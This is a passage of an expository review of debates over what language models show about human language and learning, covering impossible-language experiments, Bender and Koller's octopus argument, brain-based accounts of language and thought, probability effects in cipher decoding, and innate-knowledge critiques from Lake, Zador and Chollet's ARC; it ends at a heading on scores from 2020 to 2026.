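In their *New York Times* essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". To support this, they linked to a single experiment, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on altered English, some of it reversed. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

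In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim on a Transformer. They made a dozen impossible versions of English, trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each, and repeated every training run five times. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

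- **Shuffled words.** When each sentence had its words in a new random order, GPT-2 did worst. It did slightly better when all sentences of the same length had the same scrambled order, and better still when the shuffling stayed within small groups of words.
- **Reversed words.** Sentences written backwards, wholly or in part, were nearly as easy as the ordinary version.
- **Counting.** In this version, the ending of a verb became a separate marker four words further on, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" put the marker after "bookshelf". Overall perplexity hardly changed, but the model predicted the marker less well than when it came straight after the verb.

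Ordinary English was the easiest to learn in every group, and Kallini and colleagues concluded that their results strongly challenged Chomsky's claim. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same results in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They argue that any learner would struggle with some of the languages, because randomly shuffled words have no order to learn and a different scramble for every sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They think the relevant evidence is the languages GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English.

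Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found a flaw in the counting test. The test compares a marker four words away from the verb with a marker next to it, and a distant marker is harder to predict whatever the rule. Linguists claim that people prefer distant relations based on structure to those based on counting. To test that, the comparison language would need to put its marker at the end of the verb's object, so that "He clean it S with a big red broom", where S is the marker, is compared with "He clean it with a big S red broom".

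In 2025 two groups extended the experiment beyond English and disagreed. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, found that GPT-2 learned real languages better than their scrambled versions in 11 of 12 cases, with Italian a near tie. The pattern did not always hold across languages, as real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder to learn than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared real languages with altered versions of them 54 times. The real one was easier in 28, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892).

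The three experiments differ in several ways:

| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real languages | English | 12 | 9 |
| Training text for each | About 100 million words | About 10 million words | About 90 million words |
| Units of text | Word pieces | Mostly word pieces | Whole words, split at spaces |
| Runs of each model | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |
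| Random shuffling | Yes | No | No |
| Changes that keep most neighbours together | Some | None except full reversal | Several |

The last two rows probably explain a good deal. Ziv and colleagues left out the random shuffle, on which GPT-2 does worst, and added milder changes, such as swapping the first and third words of a sentence. GPT-2 did worse on the real language than on the version with first and third words swapped in seven of nine languages, and the same was true of full reversal. But when they swapped the words in each pair, GPT-2 did better on the real language in eight of nine. Their count also treats small and large differences alike, and many of their pairs of learning curves almost coincided. The reported computing time implies that they ran each model only once, so some of the small differences could be due to chance. They concede that their text processing and training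 settings might have affected the results, but argue that a sound method should hold up under such choices.

The settings seem to matter. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's loss on reversed English was more than twice its loss on ordinary English, a far bigger gap than Kallini and colleagues found. This result also came from one run per condition.

The results suggest that GPT-2 more easily learns languages in which words that help to predict each other stand close together, which is Kallini and colleagues' own explanation. Reversal keeps neighbours together and shuffling separates them. The claim of "equal facility" was therefore too strong, but GPT-2's bias isn't the preference for structure that linguists attribute to children. The dispute also has little bearing on what models will be able to do, because a machine that could learn every impossible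 language as easily as English would be a poor model of a child but no worse at English.

### The essay's other claims

Readers who tried "John is too stubborn to talk to" on ChatGPT got the right interpretation. Chomsky and colleagues had thought a mistake likely because a program that matches patterns might treat the sentence like "John ate", which means that John ate something, and take it to mean that John will not talk to someone. That would be a sensible guess for a network trained on only those few sentences, but ChatGPT was trained on a great many of the form "too X to Y".

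The premise of that example, that such programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", was closer to the truth in 2023 than it is now. *Can Chat GPT solve a Linguistics Exam?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT defined the terms of syntax correctly but did worse at analysing sentences, and defended its answers with tests that do not identify phrases. Two years later, according to Pohl's account for the university, Gašper Beguš and colleagues at Berkeley gave several models a range of linguistic problems, including rules of made-up languages. Most failed, but the best could analyse sentences like a trained linguist. However, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues found in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* that OpenAI's o3-mini-high failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure.

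The essay also cited a conversation in which ChatGPT would not take a position on making Mars habitable for humans, and treated this as moral indifference "born of unintelligence". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, replied in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that the company had trained ChatGPT to avoid taking such positions because it was a consumer product.

The largest forecast in the essay is that machine minds surpassing human brains in insight and creativity "cannot" arrive while programs like ChatGPT dominate AI. It has no date or test, so it remains open. The authors did expect these programs to be useful in "some narrow domains", such as computer programming and rhymes for light verse. Programming turned out not to be narrow, since models now complete software tasks that take a person a working week. They also wrote that the predictions of machine learning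 systems "will always be superficial and dubious", which is hard to reconcile with such systems' correct solutions to research-level mathematics problems.

### The dispute as it stands

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi (2024) argued that language models had disproved generative linguistics. He wrote that they learn syntax from data without innate grammar and have "few apparent problems" with agreement or pronouns, each the subject of many dissertations. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the GPT-2 experiment with impossible English, take the milder position that models can teach linguists something about structure and learning because some of the models' preferences match patterns in human languages.

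In 2023, Thomas Bever, Chomsky and two others called such networks engineering achievements but poor models of the mind, because text alone leaves out the infant's biology and development. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues go further and call the models useless for linguistics. They contrast children, who build structures even without relevant input, with systems that need vast amounts of text. They also compare the energy use of brains and data centres, but that comparison is not evidence about what a network can learn.

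Part of the disagreement is over whether neural networks count as learners without innate knowledge. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* argues that they do not, because engineers keep the designs that learn language well and discard the rest, much as evolution does. If so, a language model's success doesn't show that language can be learned without built-in help, though the help that engineers selected is not a grammar. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried to give networks something closer to a grammar, but according to Bowers and Mitchell, this did not greatly reduce the amount of data the networks needed. That result is a problem for the view that innate grammar would close the gap between children and machines.

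Piantadosi's evidence bears much more on machines than on children, because it comes from models that read thousands of lifetimes' worth of text. A network that learned from a few million words of ordinary speech, and then formed questions about the girl who can sing the way a four-year-old forms them, would directly challenge the claim about children. The companies building large models don't need to attempt this, since they can train on far more words than a child hears.

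## Predictions about what learning from text alone can give

Neural networks with no built-in grammar have learned most of English grammar from text. But understanding a recipe also requires knowing what an egg is and what happens if it stays in the pan too long. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text alone could never teach a machine what words mean. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists and linguists argued, using evidence from brain scans and stroke patients, that machines trained on text would become fluent well before they could think reliably. Later that year Thomas McCoy, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues predicted that language models would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words.

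### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to achieve with it. "Open the window!" goes with the speaker's wish that somebody open a particular window, and a listener understands it by working out that wish. Text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained on nothing else has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They illustrated this with a thought experiment:

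1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It learns to predict how B will answer A.
3. O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. As long as A makes small talk, O can probably keep this up, because the messages mostly serve to keep her company.
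4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
5. An angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot connect her words to sticks or bears, so it has nothing useful to tell her.

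On this view, more messages would not help O. People always have new things to talk about, so O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that a learner of form can only store replies or copy them from similarly worded exchanges. Chomsky made much the same assumption in 1957 when he thought a statistical model would have no basis for judging a new sentence. A network that forms general categories does not need to memorise an infinite list.

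### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the bear

In December 2019, Bender and Koller also tested the emergency on GPT-2, then OpenAI's best-known language model. They gave it the start of a story in which Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and he has only sticks, and a survivalist begins to advise him. They printed the first five continuations. One told him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another told him to place the sticks over his head. They then had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", where a pure LM is a system trained only to predict text.

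GPT-3 disproved the statement about arithmetic in May 2020, several weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. It had more than 200 times as many connections as the version of GPT-2 they had used, and was trained only to predict the next piece of text. With a few worked examples in its input, it got every two-digit addition right, and without any examples it got 77% right. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of their addition problems and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It was much worse with longer numbers, getting only about 9% of five-digit additions right.

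The result for the bear was less clear. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 commentary by the computational linguist Julian Michael, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of the same prompts. It did the sums correctly and gave reasonable advice about the bear, but only after Branwen had adjusted the wording. Michael thinks this partly supports Bender and Koller, since a person in B's place would not need such help. An experiment described in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* came closer to the original request. Taylor Webb and colleagues told GPT-3 a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, then asked how to move gumballs between two bowls using objects such as a cardboard tube. Most of its plans were elaborate and mechanically nonsensical. Webb said children can easily solve this sort of problem.

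Michael also points out a flaw in the tests. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages plausibly, and a plausible page may contain a wrong sum. Several of its continuations turned "Three plus five equals" into dialogue in a story. These continuations show that GPT-2 was trained to produce likely text rather than correct answers, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could have learned to add.

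### Meaning and behavior

Bender and Koller based their main claim on what was missing from the octopus's input, not on these answers. Michael quotes a remark by Bender in the online discussion of the paper: "The point isn't really whether O could fool A". If meaning is a relation to something outside language, and the training data contain only language, correct answers about bears don't show that a model has learned meaning. Similarly, Bender and Koller wrote that if a program trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as the best systems, their argument would imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

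Bender and Koller expected that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and Koller added in the discussion that unrestricted communication would eventually expose it. Neither described the test or said how long "eventually" might be. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had volunteers chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The volunteers took GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a persona, for the human 73% of the time. This result doesn't refute Koller, because five minutes is not unrestricted communication. GPT-4.5 was also not a pure language model, since OpenAI had trained it further on human feedback.

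It is also unclear how far real training text counts as pure form. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without their inputs or outputs, and then asked to run one. They meant this test to be absurdly unfair. Colleagues objected that the site's programs include automatic tests that specify the output expected from a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Web text is full of similar material, such as sums with their answers and hikers' accounts of how a bear reacted to them. If such text counts as a link to the world, the argument does not apply to the models companies build, and if it counts as form, models have learned far more from form than the octopus story suggests they would.

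*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 people in language technology, in which 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The even split is unsurprising when people disagree about what would count as understanding. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the test that asks what "it" refers to in sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the test, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered that it would then not be the test they had thought it was. She was right to be suspicious, because later researchers found clues in the questions that made them easier than intended, but someone who always responds this way can't learn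 from a machine's success.

### Language and thought in the brain

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (first circulated in January 2023), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues avoided the word "meaning" by dividing language use into two kinds of skill. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a sense of the situation and an idea of what other people think.

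Their evidence that these are different skills comes from brain scans. Fedorenko has volunteers read sentences and strings of invented words in a scanner. A set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds more strongly to the sentences. The location of these areas varies from person to person, so her group maps them in each volunteer before giving that volunteer other tasks. In a 2011 study, the areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, music and tests of short-term memory. Ivanova and colleagues found in 2020 that reading computer code mainly engaged a different network, which is active during many kinds of difficult problem.

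Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Evidence on that comes from people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe grammatical problems. The men had trouble with sentences in which subject and object can trade places, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John saw Mary". They could still do sums in which the order of the numbers matters and work out expressions with brackets. Other patients who have lost nearly all their language can play chess, follow cause and effect, or guess what somebody else believes.

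Mahowald and colleagues inferred that a machine's fluent language is not good evidence that it thinks, and that its poor reasoning is not good evidence that it lacks language. Training a model to predict the next word directly rewards formal competence, such as grammar, because every sentence has grammar. It rewards reasoning only when the next word depends on it. They therefore expected models to be good at the form of language but uneven at using it, and argued that a model that uses language as people do would need additional abilities, perhaps with separate mechanisms.

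Two steps in this argument are open to question. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic before brain damage impaired their language. Their cases show that an adult can calculate without grammar, but not that language is unnecessary for learning to calculate. And even if the brain keeps language and reasoning apart, that doesn't limit what a network can learn from text, because people write their reasoning down. A model that correctly predicts the last line of sums it has never seen has to do something equivalent to the calculation.

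GPT-3 wrote fluently and could add two-digit numbers but not five-digit ones, which fits the predicted pattern well. The prediction deserves only partial credit as a forecast, because by January 2023 anyone who had used GPT-3 could see that it wrote better than it reasoned. Mahowald and colleagues were largely explaining something already known. Only their claim about what developers would need to add concerned the future.

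### Reasoning training and tools

Developers did add to next-word training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Companies also connected their models to calculators, search engines and programs that run code. In the 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues noted that functional competence often required specialized training or outside modules. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. These results support the view that next-word training alone was not enough for reliable reasoning.

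Other evidence fits less well. People with severe aphasia can still think without language, whereas o1 and its successors reason mostly by writing text, which the same network produces one piece at a time. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) also noted, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, that the vast majority of the training data and computation still went into predicting text. Further training may therefore have worked so well partly because the models had already learned much of the necessary knowledge from text.

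Researchers have also looked for separate mechanisms inside the networks. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared how 18 language models respond to sentences and to invented words, as neuroscientists do with people. In every model they found units that responded selectively to language, and disabling these units severely damaged the model's performance on language tasks. They found units specialised for reasoning or for thinking about other people in only some of the models. So models seem to develop something like the brain's language areas, but they don't seem to need a separate system for thought to answer questions that involve reasoning or other people.

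### Embers of autoregression

McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues made the most precise prediction of the three groups. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) starts from the fact that language models spend most of their training on autoregression, which means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it. Much as John Anderson had done for human memory, the researchers asked what a system would be like if it suited its task, in this case predicting internet text. They concluded that its accuracy on a given task should depend on how common the task is in such text, how probable the correct answer is and, less strongly, how probable the input is, even when probability makes no difference to the right answer.

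Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The writer replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "table" becomes "gnoyr" and "cable" becomes "pnoyr". To decode the message, one counts 13 places back for each letter, and it doesn't matter whether the message makes sense. A language model, however, behaves as if it weighed the letters against what people usually write:

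P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model counts letters unreliably and has to decode a sentence that reads "The family sat down to eat at the cable". The coded letters "pnoyr" favor "cable" over "table" by 20 to 1. But given the preceding words, "table" is 500 times as probable as "cable". Combining the two gives odds of 500 ÷ 20 = 25 to 1 for "table", so the model will probably write the wrong word. If the sentence had ended in "table", the letters and the context would have agreed, and the odds for "table" would have been 20 × 500 = 10,000 to 1.

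GPT-4 decoded 51% of the shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. It also did far better with a shift of 13, which people on the internet have long used to hide jokes and plot details, than with rarer shifts. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks in all and found that probability influenced the results throughout. For example, GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a formula that is just as simple but has no common use.

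The predictions were published together with experiments on existing models, so later models provided a better test. In 2024 Akshara Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 write out its steps when decoding single words. Its accuracy rose, but still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. McCoy and colleagues then tested an early version of o1. It was much better than GPT-4 at rare variants of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But on the cipher it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Even when o1 got an improbable case right, it tended to write more reasoning than it did for a probable one.

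The o1 result is good evidence for the forecast because OpenAI had trained the model specifically to reason, and it still showed the same pattern, though it failed less often. Models that can run code can now easily avoid this weakness, since a short program decodes any shift cipher, whatever the message means. This reduces the prediction's practical importance more than its accuracy, because the prediction was about what the network does without help.

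### Controls from the study of infants and animals

The cipher experiment compares two versions of a task that differ in one respect. Psychologists who study animals and babies depend on comparisons like this, because their subjects can't explain what they are doing. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask it questions whose answers they didn't know.

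In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden character trying to climb a hill. One figure pushed it up, another pushed it down, and most infants later reached for the helper. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants preferred the figure that had pushed it down. The original preference might have come from liking the bouncing.

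The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI researchers have not generally adopted such methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI systems as a form of "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to study them with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she gives several reasons to distrust a simple score:

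- **Memory.** GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.
- **The wrong clue.** A network that classified skin lesions was likelier to call one malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did.
- **Irrelevant details.** Researchers at Apple added useless facts to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models did dramatically worse on such problems than on the originals.
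- **Tests made for people.** Exams such as the bar exam assume that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet.

This problem existed before chatbots. BERT, the Google model that learned to prefer structural rules for forming questions, scored close to humans on a test of judging arguments. Mitchell and Krakauer report that many of the answers could be predicted from words such as "not". When researchers balanced the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

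Mitchell concludes that success at one task often predicts success at similar tasks for people, but not for AI. If she is right, forecasters who extend a trend in test scores to the work those tests are supposed to represent will often expect too much. Her evidence is a set of particular failures, though, and she doesn't predict how long they will last. Tests that rule out every shortcut can also show that a model has more ability than its critics think, if the model passes them.

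### "Just predicting words"

Many critics dismiss language models without such tests because the models only predict the next word. Hussain and colleagues, who are psychologists, object that these critics don't identify any ability the models lack. They compare the dismissal to calling people "just next-child producers" because evolution selects for having descendants. A simple goal can produce a complicated system, and predicting text well may require modeling the plans and beliefs of the people who wrote it. Hussain and colleagues add that some influential theories also describe the human brain as a predictor, so the critics would have to explain why prediction is insufficient only in machines.

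This is a good reply to the slogan, but it doesn't show that prediction produces every ability. Hussain and colleagues accept that the question is open. They exempt from their criticism Bender and Koller, who specify what they think is missing, and McCoy and colleagues, who measure particular weaknesses. They ask researchers to hold people and models to the same standard, since people also fall for irrelevant details and misleading contexts. A control experiment on a model therefore needs a group of people doing the same task.

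### Why patterns were easier to score

No list of successes can disprove Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form would fail some test, because its defenders can always propose another test. McCoy and colleagues predicted where a model would do well and where it would do badly, which can be checked within a single model, however good it is overall. They would have been wrong if GPT-4 had decoded improbable sentences as well as probable ones. Mahowald and colleagues' prediction is easier to test than Bender and Koller's but harder to test than McCoy and colleagues'. They named the kinds of skill that would lag, but gave no measure of reliable reasoning and no date.

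When Bender and Koller made a forecast about a specific task, it failed quickly. GPT-3 could add small numbers less than six months after they had tried GPT-2. On competition problems, the weakness in mathematical reasoning that Mahowald and colleagues described in January 2023 lasted until about 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved research-level problems. Progress has been slower on work that calls for judgement. o1 still decoded ciphers more accurately when the answer was probable text, a year after McCoy and colleagues had described this effect.

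## Innate knowledge as the missing ingredient: Lake, Zador and the ARC tests

Bender, Koller and other critics of learning from text thought machines were getting the wrong kind of experience. Other researchers thought machines lacked something before their training began. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a child can recognise a new letter after seeing it once. One explanation is that animals and babies are born knowing something about objects, agents, numbers and space, and so have less to learn. Chomsky had made a similar argument about grammar.

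### What infants expect of the world

The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls this early equipment "core knowledge". Her evidence comes from how long babies look at things. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes such experiments, in which an infant sees one scene until it loses interest and then sees another that differs in some respect. An infant who looks longer at the new scene has probably noticed the difference.

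In 1992 Spelke and colleagues showed four-month-olds a ball falling behind a screen, then raised the screen to reveal the ball on the floor. Next they put a shelf in the ball's path. The babies looked longer when the ball turned up on the floor under the shelf than when it lay on the shelf, although they had seen it on the floor before. The infants seemed to expect that solid objects cannot pass through each other.

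According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, the strongest version of the hypothesis is that infants have distinct systems for physics, psychology, number and space. There is better evidence that expectations about these domains appear early than that they are innate, since a four-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at objects.

### The Characters Challenge

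Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which came out in a journal in 2017, listed what they thought the neural networks of the day were missing. Besides Brenden Lake and Tomer Ullman, they were Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, all cognitive scientists. Their ingredients were:

- an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's goals and beliefs, which they called "start-up software";
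- causal models, which explain why something happens as well as predicting it;
- compositionality, the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts;
- learning to learn, so that each task makes the next one easier;
- a way to combine quick recognition with slower planning.

Lake and his co-authors claimed that machines which learn and think like people "will have to reach beyond current engineering trends". They did not say that programmers must build in the ingredients they proposed, and they exempted AI that does not try to imitate people. So their paper makes a claim about what human-like learning requires, and hardly any claim about what other machines could do.

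Lake and his colleagues proposed two tests. The first uses Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The learner sees one image of a new character and must find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had written a program for this called Bayesian Program Learning. It treats a character as a small program for moving a pen, made of strokes and the relations between them. From recordings of people drawing other alphabets, it learns which strokes and relations are common. When it sees a new character, it looks for likely pen movements that would produce the image, then asks which of the 20 candidates the same movements could also have produced. The table gives error rates from Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*:

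| Learner | Errors after practice on 30 alphabets (%) | Errors after practice on 5 alphabets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 or less | |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3 | about 4 |
| Simple neural network, 2015 | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| Prototypical network, 2017 | 13.7 | 30.1 |

The people had years of practice with at least one alphabet, which is why the column for five alphabets may be the fairer comparison.

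Neural networks made fewer errors when they had more training examples. When the researchers created extra characters by rotating the existing ones, the prototypical network's error rate fell to 6.0%. Another network, trained on rotated and distorted images, had an error rate of 1.5%, lower than people's. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that the challenge's creators still considered it unsolved, because no deep network matched people without such heavy additions to its training. But most researchers had adopted an easier version, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) called recent results on that version almost perfect.

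Lake and colleagues also wanted a single system to draw new examples, copy a character stroke by stroke and invent new characters. Their own program drew new examples so well that only 3 of 48 judges could reliably tell them from human drawings. As of 2019, no other system had attempted all the tasks.

### Frostbite

The second test was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. By 2015, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a network called DQN on 49 Atari games, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them. On Frostbite, after 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score after similar amounts of play, but after two hours one of them was barely better than random button-pressing.

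Ullman and Tenenbaum each tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. With at most 20 minutes of practice, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in their best sessions. The tester's score of 4,335 was an average over 30 sessions, so comparing it with their best scores favors them a little, but both practiced for far less than 924 hours.

A reviewer objected that people and DQN were not doing the same task, because a person brings years of experience to the game and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point.

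In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester on all 57 games of the standard set, but it needed tens of billions of frames, or decades of continuous play, on the hardest. A year later, EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, trained on only two hours of play per game, the same as the tester. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, as Lake and colleagues had recommended, but it had no built-in knowledge of objects or agents. It beat the tester on the median game but scored only about 300 points on Frostbite.

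### Zador's argument from the genome

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made the stronger claim that most of what animals do is not learned, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. Evolution favors innate skill because an animal that has 98% of its adult ability on its first day will usually outcompete one that needs a month to reach that level.

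The knowledge has to be in the genome, and Zador calculated how much fits:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 1 gigabyte, or an hour of streaming video.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, so about 10¹⁴ connections.
3. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits.
4. The whole wiring diagram would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 460,000 gigabytes.

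The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, by a factor of roughly half a million, which Zador rounds up to a million. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome can specify them all. A mammal's genome can only supply rules for wiring, and Zador thinks this "genomic bottleneck" is useful because rules that have to be short are also likely to be general. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* turns this idea into a model with two nested loops, in which evolution improves the genome and each animal learns within its lifetime.

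The genome's size also limits how much knowledge can be innate. A gigabyte that has to describe the whole body leaves little room for detailed knowledge of the world, so the argument fits better with a short list of innate principles like Spelke's than with a large store of facts.

Zador also forecast that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve" general intelligence, because people use the term to mean a particular set of human abilities. He thought that scaling up current methods would probably not produce the intelligence of a dog, a mouse or even a spider. Since language and reasoning evolved recently, he suggested that engineers first aim for the intelligence of a mouse, from which human intelligence might be a small step.

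Language models now solve research-level mathematics problems, although nobody has built a machine with the all-round competence of a mouse. Zador was right that physical skill is hard for machines, but AI systems acquired language and reasoning without mastering it first.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Defenders of neural networks reply that comparing a network's training with a child's is unfair, because evolution had already shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. A network's pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, has to do the work of evolution as well. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On this view, a child's learning should be compared with how a finished model learns from the few examples or instructions a user gives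 it, which it does quickly.

Zador had anticipated this reply. He wrote that it would be about as accurate to call the training of neural networks "supervised evolution" as to call it learning. But he objected to treating the two as equivalent, because evolution has to pass everything through the genome, while a network that starts from an earlier network's connections inherits most or all of them. Llama 3.1's 405 billion connections take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly as much data as 800 human genomes. Pretraining also gives the model what a child has to learn after birth, including English and chemistry, so it corresponds to evolution, upbringing and schooling together. The reply explains why a trained model can learn quickly, but it doesn't show that the whole process uses as little data as a child does.

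### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test that would not reward a machine for the amount of practice it had had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can "buy" skill at any known task with enough data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. In simplified form:

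intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the length of the extra program needed to get from the simplest solution of the training examples to a solution of the real task, divided by the length of that solution. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the simplest program that fits the examples also passes the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task does not measure generalisation. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks and each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other 990, the first is 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 times as intelligent.

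Comparing people and machines fairly requires tasks that assume the same prior knowledge for both. Chollet took his list from Spelke's core knowledge, and built a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and an output grid, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input, correct in every cell. This is a simplified version of one of them, where R is red and B is blue:

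```
Example 1                Example 2                Test
input      output        input      output        input      output
. . . . .  . . . . .     . . R . .  . . . . .     . . . . .
R . . . B  . . . R B     . . . . .  . . . . .     . . . . .     ?
. . . . .  . . . . .     . . . . .  . . R . .     B . . . R
. . . . .  . . . . .     . . B . .  . . B . .     . . . . .
```

The red cell moves towards the blue one until they touch, so in the test it ends up next to the blue cell on the left. People see this at once, presumably because they treat the red cell as an object that keeps existing as it moves and stops when it hits something.

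Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. He said general AI systems "should hard-code as fundamental priors these core knowledge principles", and suggested a program that would search through combinations of hand-written operations, such as "find the objects" or "move until contact".

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

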